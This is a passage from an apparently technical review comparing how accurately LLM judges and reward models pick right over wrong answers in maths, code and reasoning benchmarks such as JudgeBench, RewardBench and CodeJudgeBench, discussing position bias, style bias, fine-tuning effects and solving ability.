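Prometheus 2 7B was right in both answer orders on 34.86% of pairs and changed its verdict on 52.29%, which gives an average accuracy of about 61%. The larger 8x7B model was right in both orders on 40.29% and changed its verdict on 40.00%, which gives about 60%. These estimates are rough because the smaller model gave no usable verdict in 73 of its 700 judgments and the larger one in 41. They suggest that both models can tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, but that their verdicts often change when the order of the answers does.

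### Results by category

The table shows the share of pairs each judge got right under JudgeBench's own scoring. Tan and colleagues gave the Prometheus models the official Prometheus rubric for factual validity. The GPT-4o and o3-mini judges were prompted to write their own answer before comparing the two in each pair. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying, and "high" is its highest reasoning setting.

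| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 38.31% | 25.51% | 35.71% | 42.86% | 34.86% |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 41.56% | 39.80% | 50.00% | 23.81% | 40.29% |
| Skywork 70B, fine-tuned judge | 55.84% | 55.10% | 73.21% | 47.62% | 57.43% |
| Skywork 27B, scalar reward model | 59.74% | 66.33% | 83.93% | 50.00% | 64.29% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 50.65% | 54.08% | 75.00% | 59.52% | 56.57% |
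| o3-mini (high), prompted | 67.53% | 89.80% | 87.50% | 100.00% | 80.86% |

The coding scores come from only 42 pairs, so their sampling error is large. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion right and n is the number of pairs. For Prometheus 2 7B on coding, that is √(0.4286 × 0.5714 / 42), or about 7.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 15 points either way. The model scored seven points higher on coding than on maths, but this difference has a standard error of about 10 points and could easily be due to chance. The larger model scored 26 points lower on coding than on maths, a difference of almost three standard errors, so it is probably real.

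Across all 350 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 points. Prometheus 2 7B is therefore clearly above the 25% expected from coin flips, but the scores don't establish that the larger model is better than the smaller one. A third version, trained further on BiGGen Bench answers, scored 39.43%. It gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 judgments, sometimes writing "10/10" or "Neither A nor B" instead.

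The five scalar reward models scored between 59.43% and 64.29% overall, and four got exactly half of the coding pairs right, the score expected from guessing. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.29%. Llama-3.1-8B, the chat model of the same size that Tan and colleagues treat as its base, scored 40.86% as a prompted judge. They take this gap as a sign that a weak model can learn to judge a stronger one, but part of it comes from the scoring, because only the prompted judge could lose points by changing its verdict.

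Reasoning made a larger difference. o3-mini's score rose from 70.57% at its lowest reasoning setting to 76.57% and then 80.86% at higher settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without extended reasoning, scored 64.29%, close to its accuracy when solving the same problems.

### Easy and hard science questions

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, built KUDGE, a test in Korean and English that includes an easy and a hard set of questions with known answers. The easy set draws on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and covers college physics, college maths, high school chemistry and high school geography. The hard set uses graduate-level science questions from GPQA. For each question, a model wrote 32 worked answers, and the researchers kept one right and one wrong.

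| Judge, English pairs | Easy set, 282 pairs | Hard set, 99 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, prompted | 83.1% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-Large, prompted | 79.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2-72B, prompted | 78.9% | 41.4% |
| OffsetBias 8B, scalar reward model | 73.7% | 34.3% |
| FsfairX 8B, scalar reward model | 81.2% | 19.2% |
| Skywork 8B, scalar reward model | 72.9% | 18.2% |
| Skywork 27B, scalar reward model | 81.6% | 10.1% |

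The reward models matched much larger prompted judges on the easy set, but their scores fell sharply on the hard set, to between 9.6% and 26.8% when averaged over the two languages. Random guessing would score 50% on either set.

Son and colleagues suggest that the reward models did badly because they are small. Small size could explain a score near 50%, since a model that can't follow graduate physics has to guess, but not a score of 10%, which is about eight standard errors below chance. The 27-billion-parameter model consistently preferred the wrong answer, and reversing its verdicts would have made it the best judge in the table. The wrong answers may share some feature that these reward models favour, or the set may contain an error, but we can't tell which from the published scores.

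Other evidence suggests that the collapse isn't typical of hard science. On JudgeBench's knowledge pairs, which GPT-4o also wrote, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 59.74%. KUDGE's two sets also differ in authorship as well as difficulty, because GPT-4o wrote the hard answers and EXAONE 3.0, a much weaker model, wrote the easy ones. Still, a reward model that scores wrong answers above correct ones is worse than one that scores at random, because training on its scores would teach a generator to make mistakes.

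### More kinds of reasoning

JudgeBench's 350 pairs leave out many kinds of problem. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which also presents a way to train judges, applies the same procedure to GPT-4o's answers to make ReasoningJudgeBench. It has 1,483 pairs in four groups: maths, multi-hop questions that require several linked steps, specialist subjects, and "everyday" reasoning about causes, patterns and common sense. The sources include olympiad problems and the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American maths competition.

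Xu and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders. Prometheus 2 7B scored 18.9%, Prometheus 2 8x7B 26.0%, and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, 73.1%. The smaller Prometheus did worse than coin flips, which can happen when a judge favours one position or fails to give a usable verdict. o1 did best on maths, at 90.4%, and worst on everyday reasoning, at 58.2%. Prometheus 2 7B also did best on maths, at 29.2%.

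The researchers also reran JudgeBench. Prometheus 2 8x7B scored 38.6%, close to the earlier result, but the 7B model scored only 24.9%, which is no better than random guessing and ten points lower than Tan and colleagues had found on the same pairs. The smaller model's score evidently depends a good deal on how the test is set up.

### Code judging on a larger scale

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 5,352 pairs of right and wrong answers to programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The wrong answers came from stronger models than GPT-4o, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge, which can't run code, has three tasks. In code generation, it picks the program that solves the problem. In code repair, it also sees a faulty program with its error message and picks the fix that works. In test generation, it picks the test whose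 expected output is correct.

The table gives accuracy averaged over both orders, so guessing earns 50%. Prometheus-14B is the largest M-Prometheus model.

| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
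| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |

With more than 2,000 pairs for code generation, the standard error is about one point, so these differences are much more reliable than those on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs. Qwen3-8B had no special training as a judge, yet it beat Prometheus-14B and two fine-tuned judges with 70 billion parameters each.

Jiang and colleagues also divided the pairs into easy, medium and hard, according to how many of the strongest judges got each one right. Low scores on the hard pairs therefore partly result from how the pairs were sorted, and scores on the easy pairs are more informative. On the easy code generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98.9% right, while the fine-tuned judge Prometheus-14B got 75.7%.

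Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 90.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs correctly, 82.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 72.9% of its own. Most other judges were also less accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's pairs than on Claude's, which suggests that the errors in them were harder to spot.

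Direct assessment worked badly. When ten reasoning models scored each program separately from 1 to 5, between 37% and 60% of pairs tied. Qwen3-32B scored the right program higher in 39% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 11%, and both the same in 49%. Tied scores can't be used to favour the working program in reranking or reinforcement learning.

### RewardBench and its successors

Many developers have reported their progress on *RewardBench* (2024), an older and more general test. Frick and colleagues count 2,985 questions across four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The Reasoning category pairs correct maths solutions with incorrect ones and working programs with buggy ones.

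Scores in that category soon stopped distinguishing the best models. Tan and colleagues report a top score of 97% and suspect that models had trained on material from the test. The maths pairs come from step-by-step labels that Lightman and colleagues published, which many developers use to train reward models.

The errors may also be too easy to find. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 judges, including JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, both scored 99–100% on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible in the program. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, where the judge has to trace what the program does, JEV scored 21.4 points lower than GPT-6 Astra.

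A reward model can score well on RewardBench and still judge poorly on other tests. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 93.8% on RewardBench, but 64.3% on JudgeBench and 9.6% on KUDGE's hard set. Frick and colleagues found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a generator.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the prompts in the original RewardBench with new ones written by people, and models scored about 20 points lower on average. It has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). In every category except ties, the judge has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score about 25%.

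RM-Bench tests whether style can mislead a judge. It presents the right and wrong answers to each question in three writing styles, which makes nine pairs. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Li and colleagues ran three judges on pairs from 500 questions. GPT-6 scored 91.8% when the two answers shared a style and 90.1% on the hard pairs. JEV's score fell from 85.4% to 76.6%, and a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored 70.6% on the hard pairs. JEV trailed GPT-6 most on hard pairs in maths and code, by more than 20 points.

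### Comparing chat with maths

The 0.897 correlation from the first Prometheus paper and the 34.86% accuracy from JudgeBench can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. The correlation measures how closely Prometheus's scores for 45 chat answers of varied quality followed human scores when the judge had a reference answer for each. The accuracy measures how often a different version of Prometheus picked the right answer from two similar ones without a reference. A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores even if it can't separate answers of nearly equal quality, and JudgeBench consists entirely of pairs that are hard to separate.

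Pairwise accuracy allows a more informative comparison for Prometheus 2 because the same measure applies to both chat and JudgeBench. The 8x7B model agreed with people on 72.0% to 85.5% of chat pairs, depending on the test, and its estimated average accuracy on JudgeBench is about 60%. The 7B model agreed with people on 70.8% to 75.1% of chat pairs, and its estimated average on JudgeBench is about 61%. Random guessing would score 50% in every case. Both models did noticeably worse on JudgeBench, although these percentages come from different studies with different prompts.

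Xu and colleagues compared the consistency of 11 judges, meaning the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same answer in both orders. Consistency was much lower on JudgeBench than on three sets of pairs about general helpfulness, long answers and summaries. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, but a judge that often changes its verdict when the order changes can't be relying on a sound check of the answers.

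Li and colleagues used the same instructions for chat and for problems with known solutions, and in both cases measured accuracy on a single reading of each pair.

| Judge | RewardBench, 1,500 pairs | JudgeBench, 350 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B, scalar reward model | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 88.9% |
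| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |

The six judges score within five points of one another on RewardBench but differ by up to 29 points on JudgeBench. RewardBench is only partly a chat test, but Li and colleagues also grouped pairs from several benchmarks by skill, which separates chat quality from logic puzzles. JEV scored 86.1% on chat quality and 68.4% on logic puzzles, while GPT-6 scored 83.9% and 95.9%.

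Chat was easier to judge for JEV, as is commonly claimed, but not for GPT-6. A capable judge can work out the definite answer to a logic puzzle, but people disagree about which of two chat replies is better, which limits how well any judge can match their choices. The subject matters less than the work a judge has to do. JEV kept up with GPT-6 when the evidence was plain in the text, even in code, but fell behind when it had to derive or trace a result.

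### The standing of judges in 2026

Later in 2026, Subramanian tested newer models on several of the same benchmarks in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. The next table gives the best score on each benchmark from either his study or Li and colleagues'.

| Benchmark | Score for guessing | Best judge | Accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, 350 pairs | 50% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.7% | Subramanian |
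| RewardBench, 1,500 pairs | 50% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | Li and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, 300 cases | 25% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.5% | Subramanian |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 50% | GPT-6 Astra | 90.1% | Li and colleagues |

GPT-6's JudgeBench score can't be compared directly with o3-mini's 80.86%, because neither 2026 study requires the judge to be right with the answers in both orders, as JudgeBench's original scoring does. GPT-6 was wrong on 6.9% of pairs when tested in a single order. If it is equally accurate in the other order, it is wrong in at least one order on at most 13.8% of pairs, so it would get at least 86.2% under the original scoring.

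Human review suggests that the gap between strong and weak judges is real. A reviewer who couldn't see the official labels or the judges' verdicts checked the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which JEV and GPT-6 disagreed. The reviewer agreed with GPT-6 on 57 pairs and JEV on one, and couldn't decide on 11. Some of the rise in scores since 2024 could come from contamination, because JudgeBench's questions have been public for years.

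The finding that strong general-purpose models barely beat guessing on JudgeBench applied to GPT-4o in 2024 but doesn't apply to the leading reasoning models of 2026. On RewardBench, the top scores may be close to the limit that the labels allow. Li and colleagues examined pairs and factual questions that at least ten of 13 other judges got "wrong" and found that many of their official labels were doubtful.

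Judges that don't reason before giving a verdict still often pick the wrong answer. On JudgeBench, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1% without reasoning. The newer Skywork reward model scored 71.1%, only modestly better than the 59–64% its predecessors scored in 2024, even though it has one of the highest RewardBench scores.

Small models don't have to fail as Prometheus does. Subramanian tested Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model with about half as many parameters as the smaller Prometheus 2 model. It scored 65.6% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.0% with up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, although he tested the reasoning version with each pair of answers in only one order. With reasoning, each judgment took about two minutes on a laptop.

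The best models are now less sensitive to answer order, but some small ones are still highly sensitive. Subramanian tested 14 models that, like JEV, return a verdict without writing text. The strongest changed between 8% and 13% of their JudgeBench verdicts when he swapped the answers' order, while a 4-billion-parameter model called Kev-4B changed 39%. Elaborate wrong answers still mislead even the most accurate models of this type. On the full RM-Bench, the best of the four he tested scored 92.4% on pairs where the right answer was more elaborate, but 82.1% where the wrong one was.

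Even a strong reasoning model can fail to detect invented facts when it has no source to check. Li and colleagues gave three judges 200 general answers, without sources, that people had labelled for whether they contained invented facts. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels 56.0% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and JEV 53.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.4's average confidence in its verdicts was nevertheless 96%. A judge can find a wrong maths answer by working through the problem, but reasoning alone can't supply a fact that the judge doesn't know.

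Developers have a strong financial reason to use small or fast judges as rewards, even though these judges still make many mistakes on hard maths and code. Li and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 judgments at about $12 for GPT-6 and four cents for JEV. The million grades needed for a large training run would cost about $12,000 with GPT-6 and $44 with JEV.

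## Why judges miss reasoning errors: training data, solving ability and style

A judge that accepts wrong maths or broken programs may have seen too few of them in training, in which case training data that includes more of them would help. It may also be unable to solve the problems it grades, in which case it needs more ability or a known solution. Or it may reward answers that read well whether or not they are right, in which case it needs training that holds style constant.

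These causes can also combine. A judge that can't work out the answer still has to give a verdict, so it may rely on features that were associated with high scores in its training data.

### Judges outside their training domain

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran four fine-tuned judges on one another's tests. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of answers, the first Prometheus to score single answers, and Auto-J to do both. The last column of the table gives the correlation between each judge's scores and the target scores that GPT-4 was given when it wrote the answers.

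| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.39% | 68.17% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.44% | 68.97% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.79% | 72.17% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus 13B, comparing two answers | 24.58% | 29.03% | – |
| Prometheus 13B, scoring each answer | 54.24% | 45.25% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.24% | 75.78% | 0.742 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test but trailed it by 30 points on JudgeLM's pairs of answers, even when it scored each answer separately. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges overfit to their own way of grading and lose the ability to generalise.

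Much of the loss comes from the change in format. Prometheus gained almost 30 points on JudgeLM's pairs when it could score answers one at a time, as it had in training. The judges trained on pairs transferred much better to other pairs. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM there. Prometheus 2 also learned pairwise ranking, so the format change doesn't explain its low scores on JudgeBench.

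These tests also provide little evidence about correctness. None of the three checks answers against known solutions, and GPT-4's 84.24% on JudgeLM's pairs is partly agreement with itself, because GPT-4 also supplied the labels.

When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both produced their usual output instead. GPT-3.5 followed the same request, and its accuracy on PandaLM's pairs rose from 64.36% to 69.97%. Changing the criterion also made little difference to Prometheus 7B. On questions from HaluEval, a test for invented facts, it scored 47.9% with a prompt about factual accuracy and 48.9% with its original prompt, while GPT-4 scored 72.5%. If training has fixed what a judge writes, a user can't prompt it to check each step, which matters especially for maths and code.

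### The claim that fine-tuned judges are classifiers

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that fine-tuning turns a judge into a "task-specific classifier", a model that has learned to sort one kind of input into one set of labels. To test this, they trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna 7B, an open chat model, which generated its verdict as text. The second was the same model with a new final layer that returned only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that reads text but doesn't generate it.

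| Model | JudgeLM's pairs | PandaLM's pairs | Auto-J's pairs | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuned judge | 82.39% | 68.97% | 53.6% | 0.864 |
| Vicuna 7B, writing its verdict | 82.44% | 72.37% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna 7B, label or score only | 82.16% | 70.87% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa, label or score only | 81.30% | 72.27% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the others except on Auto-J's pairs, many of which were probably too long for it. The three new models also gave similar verdicts. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

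If a small model that can't write out its reasoning does as well as a judge that can, then a high score on these tests doesn't require written reasoning. The result also conflicts with part of the original Prometheus study. Kim and colleagues found that training on scores without feedback cut the correlation on familiar rubrics from 0.860 to 0.668, but Vicuna reached 0.846 without writing feedback.

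The claim that the judges are "overfitted" is less well supported. An overfitted model does badly on new examples from the same source, but these judges did well on them. Models trained on the same labels would also agree closely if they had all learned a sound rule. The experiment shows that the judges' skill may be shallow and that their tests can't detect this, but it doesn't measure how they judge problems that need calculation.

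### A judge built on a code model

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a different base model on the same training data, the Feedback Collection. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Code-Llama, which Meta had trained heavily on programs. On new rubrics, its correlation with the set scores was 0.761, compared with 0.847 for the usual Prometheus 7B. On Vicuna Bench, its correlation with GPT-4 was 0.470, slightly higher than Prometheus 7B's 0.457.

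Kim and colleagues read the judges' output on the seven coding questions in Vicuna Bench and reported that the Code-Llama version gave more detailed feedback and reasonable scores. They gave no accuracy figure, and seven questions are too few to show that it judges code better. Even if it does, the cause would be unclear, because a code model has both seen more programs and become better at writing them. The judge training was identical, so the result would be evidence about the base model rather than the Feedback Collection.

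### New questions and newer generators

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the training data in a more controlled way. They took olympiad-style maths problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and, like JudgeBench, paired right and wrong answers from the same generator. GPT-4o judged these pairs and explained its verdicts, some of which were right and some wrong.

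They then trained judges in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning, the method behind Prometheus, teaches a judge to imitate the explanations that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to make those explanations more likely than the ones that reached the wrong verdict. The third method combines the two. The table shows how often a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the right verdict in both answer orders on pairs from the stronger generators.

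| Training | Questions seen in training, new answers | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69% | 38.03% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.07% | 47.70% |
| DPO | 79.12% | 69.73% |
| Both | 81.31% | 71.14% |

The judge trained both ways was 10.2 points less accurate on new questions than on questions it had seen. The untrained model did equally well on both sets, so the gap comes from training rather than from harder questions. The judge may have learned something about the answers to particular problems. On MMLU-Pro, the exam questions that JudgeBench also uses, the largest such gap was 4.5 points.

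The same table is also the best evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only teaches a narrow classification. On new questions, training raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 33 points. Greater consistency alone can't explain this gain. The untrained model's average accuracy across the two orders was at most 69.0%, which assumes it was right in one order on every pair it didn't get right in both. The trained judge's average was at least 71.1%, so it must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

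Supervised fine-tuning alone added less than 10 points. Prometheus learned this way, from feedback on deliberately weak answers rather than real failed attempts. But Singh and colleagues took their new questions from the same dataset as the training questions, so their results don't show how well the skill would carry over to a subject like chemistry.

Singh and colleagues also trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older generators and tested them on answers from stronger ones. Accuracy on new maths questions fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The researchers attribute this to a failure to generalise, but the untrained models' scores also fell, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, which suggests that the stronger generators' mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining on the stronger generators' answers, which measures the effect of the training data more directly, improved accuracy on those answers by 0.3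 to 7.6 points.

### Learning a clue instead of the task

High accuracy after fine-tuning can come from a flaw in the training data. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) studied judges that find the faulty step in an AI agent's log, which is a different task from grading answers. One of its datasets has 311 logs of 30 steps each from an agent that plays text games. The dataset's creators inserted an error into each log by adding an instruction at one step and letting the agent continue. As a side effect, the agent stopped writing out its reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs.

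Xu and Gao fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on the labels, using separate tasks for training and testing. The models scored between 99.7% and 100%, while GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after each error with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. The smaller model lost 98 or 99 points, depending on the training run, and the larger one lost 31 or 36. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.

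Xu and Gao also found that inserted errors can be recognised by their wording. In another dataset, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of inserted errors, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1%. The classifier found only 20.0% of the mistakes that agents had made themselves, while GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. The two kinds of error came largely from different subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

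GPT-4 deliberately wrote weak answers to train Prometheus. Like the inserted errors, these answers may contain clues that real mistakes lack, though Xu and Gao didn't test Prometheus. Their experiment shows that a judge can score almost perfectly on new examples from its training domain without having learned to check anything.

### Fine-tuned judges that beat their base models

Fine-tuning does not always narrow a judge. Tan and colleagues found that it improved the Skywork judges on JudgeBench, where neither length nor the generator's style reveals the right answer. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 53.43%, 12.57 points above the Llama model it started from, and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 57.43%, a gain of 5.14 points. The fine-tuned judges scored higher without needing to write their own answer before comparing, as the base models did.

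The same comparison for Prometheus 2 is harder to interpret. The 7B model scored far above its base model, Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B nearly always chose the first answer with one prompt and declared a tie in 618 of 700 judgments with another. Fine-tuning clearly taught Prometheus 2 to give a usable verdict, but it may have taught the model little about correctness.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the training explanation. Judges lose accuracy when the format, the questions or the model generating the answers changes, but training on real right and wrong answers can make a judge better at telling them apart on questions outside its training data. A narrow training domain is a fault of particular datasets, including Prometheus's, rather than a result of fine-tuning itself.

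### Why checking might be easier than solving

Checking an answer can take much less work than finding one. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A judge comparing two answers has a further advantage because it only has to choose between them.

Some answers are hard to judge. A long argument can fail at any step, so the judge has to check all of it, and a program can work on most inputs but fail on one the judge doesn't test. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge that can't solve a problem probably can't grade answers to it well, which is one reason they give Prometheus a reference answer.

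Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs. Each cell below gives solving accuracy, then judging accuracy. The published table appears to swap Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths, because 67.86% matches 38 of the 56 maths questions but no whole number of the 98 reasoning questions. The table below switches them back.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
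|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.70 / 50.65% | 53.06 / 54.08% | 58.93 / 75.00% | 73.81 / 59.52% | 54.57 / 56.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.04 / 62.34% | 62.24 / 66.33% | 60.71 / 66.07% | 88.10 / 64.29% | 64.57 / 64.29% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.05 / 55.84% | 63.27 / 54.08% | 67.86 / 69.64% | 66.67 / 50.00% | 57.71 / 56.86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.12 / 49.35% | 42.86 / 42.86% | 37.50 / 64.29% | 64.29 / 26.19% | 40.29 / 47.14% |

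Tan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to solve problems is highly correlated with their ability to judge solutions. The correlation between the overall scores is 0.99, but it comes from only four models. Across the 16 combinations of model and subject, it is about 0.22. All four models solved coding problems more often than they judged them correctly, while in maths the pattern was reversed.

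A simple model of judging helps to explain the split. Suppose a judge solves the problem itself and picks the answer that matches its own. If it solves a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest, it should be right in both orders on

s + ¼(1 − s)

of the pairs. If its own wrong answers always match the wrong answer in the pair, the figure falls to s. For GPT-4o in maths, this gives a range of 59% to 69%, and its actual judging score was 75%. For Gemini the range is 38% to 53%, and the actual score was 64%. With only 56 pairs, GPT-4o's excess could be chance, but both results suggest that a judge can find errors in a solution to a problem it would have got wrong.

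By this reasoning, GPT-4o should have scored between 74% and 80% in coding, but it scored 60%. Gemini should have scored at least 64% but scored 26%, about the score expected from coin flips. A judge can compare its own final number with the numbers in two maths solutions, but it can't compare programs that way, because very different programs can both be correct and nearly identical ones can behave differently. A judge that can write a working program may therefore still be unable to tell whether someone else's works.

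GPT-4o's results under two different prompts were consistent with this. When prompted only for a verdict, it judged 66.07% of maths pairs and 61.90% of coding pairs correctly. When prompted to write its own answer first and then analyse both candidates, its maths score rose to 75.00%, but its coding score fell by one pair to 59.52%.

The comparison is limited because JudgeBench contains only questions that GPT-4o solves some of the time, so GPT-4o's solving score was bound to be middling. The table also compares only totals, which don't show whether the judge and the solver failed on the same questions, since both could score 55% and fail on mostly different ones.

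Other results also suggest that solving ability matters. Extra reasoning raised o3-mini's JudgeBench score by ten points without any judge training, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on pairs from questions it solved inconsistently. But a judge can reach some correct verdicts without full solving ability. GRM-Gemma-2B, a scalar reward model with two billion parameters, chose the right answer in 59.43% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on maths, at 64.29%, and worst on reasoning, at 53.06%.

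### Favouring the stronger model

A judge can also go wrong by trusting answers from a model that is usually right. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested prompted judges on pairs of maths answers from models of different ability. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) and MATH (competition problems). The judge had to decide whether both answers were correct, only one was, or neither was.

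The four largest judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were correct and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one answer was correct, Llama 3.1 70B correctly judged 78% of GSM8K pairs, 66% of AQUA-RAT pairs and 72% of MATH pairs.

The judges tended to choose the stronger model's answer even when it was wrong, which those averages don't show. Their accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model had the right answer, but was often below 20% when the weaker model had it.

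This tendency does little harm to a ranking of models, and the large judges consistently identified the better model of each pair. But it makes a judge much less useful for choosing individual answers. On average, the answers that Llama 3.1 70B chose were only 0.3 points more accurate than those of the better generator alone, and the gain for Qwen 2.5 14B was 0.9 points. For every judge tested, having the judge solve the problem too and taking a majority vote over the three answers worked at least as well on average.

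Stephan and colleagues suspect that the judges respond to the stronger models' style. They trained simple classifiers to predict each judge's verdict from the words in the answers or from sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time. This doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts, because a classifier can do well by guessing the most common verdict, and clear writing may accompany correct reasoning.

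Limited solving ability could produce the same pattern. When a strong model fails on a problem that a weaker one solves, something in the problem may mislead strong models, and it may mislead the judge too. The judge would then prefer the wrong answer because that answer matches the judge's own solution. Testing whether the judge can solve those problems would help separate the two explanations.

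### Style that hides a wrong answer

LLMBar tests style more directly. Each of its pairs has one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. In the natural set, the bad answers aren't designed to mislead the judge. In the four adversarial sets, the bad answer looks better on the surface, for example by being more fluent or detailed. Huang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned judges on all five sets.

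| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 7B | 53.0% | 22.4% | 17.4% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 62.0% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 46.8% | 28.3% |
| Auto-J 13B | 70.0% | 20.9% | 21.7% | 46.8% | 23.9% |
| DeBERTa | 62.0% | 26.9% | 42.4% | 55.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

Prometheus scored between 17% and 33% on the adversarial sets, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77% and random guessing would score 50%. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, because a judge that scores answers separately can give both the same score. If it tied on 40% of pairs and guessed on the rest, it would score only 30%. But JudgeLM and Auto-J, which were trained to compare answers directly, did almost as badly on most of these sets. All three scored much higher on the natural pairs, so the attractive wrong answers in the adversarial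 sets misled them.

Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model to write fluent, detailed text also makes it favor such text when judging. DeBERTa, which was not trained to write, did better than all the fine-tuned judges on every adversarial set. However, it still scored below 50% on three of the four sets, and GPT-4 did far better even though it writes fluently. The judges' training data probably contributed too, since fluent answers tend to deserve high scores in ordinary chat.

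LLMBar mostly tests whether an answer does what the user asked, not whether its reasoning is right. It shows that style can override a judge's assessment of substance, but not how often this happens in maths or code. RM-Bench gives a better idea of the size of the effect because it varies the style of right and wrong answers to the same question. JEV erred on nearly 15% of pairs there even when both answers had the same style, and elaborate wrong answers raised its error rate by about nine percentage points.

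JudgeBench provides similar evidence, since Prometheus 2 performs only slightly above chance on it. A preference for longer answers or a particular model's style can't explain that result, because neither length nor style indicates which answer is correct. The most likely explanations are that Prometheus 2 can't work through the problems itself or wasn't trained on mistakes of this kind.

### Four comparisons that separate the causes

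A developer can look for these causes in a particular judge with four comparisons, using problems whose answers a program can check.

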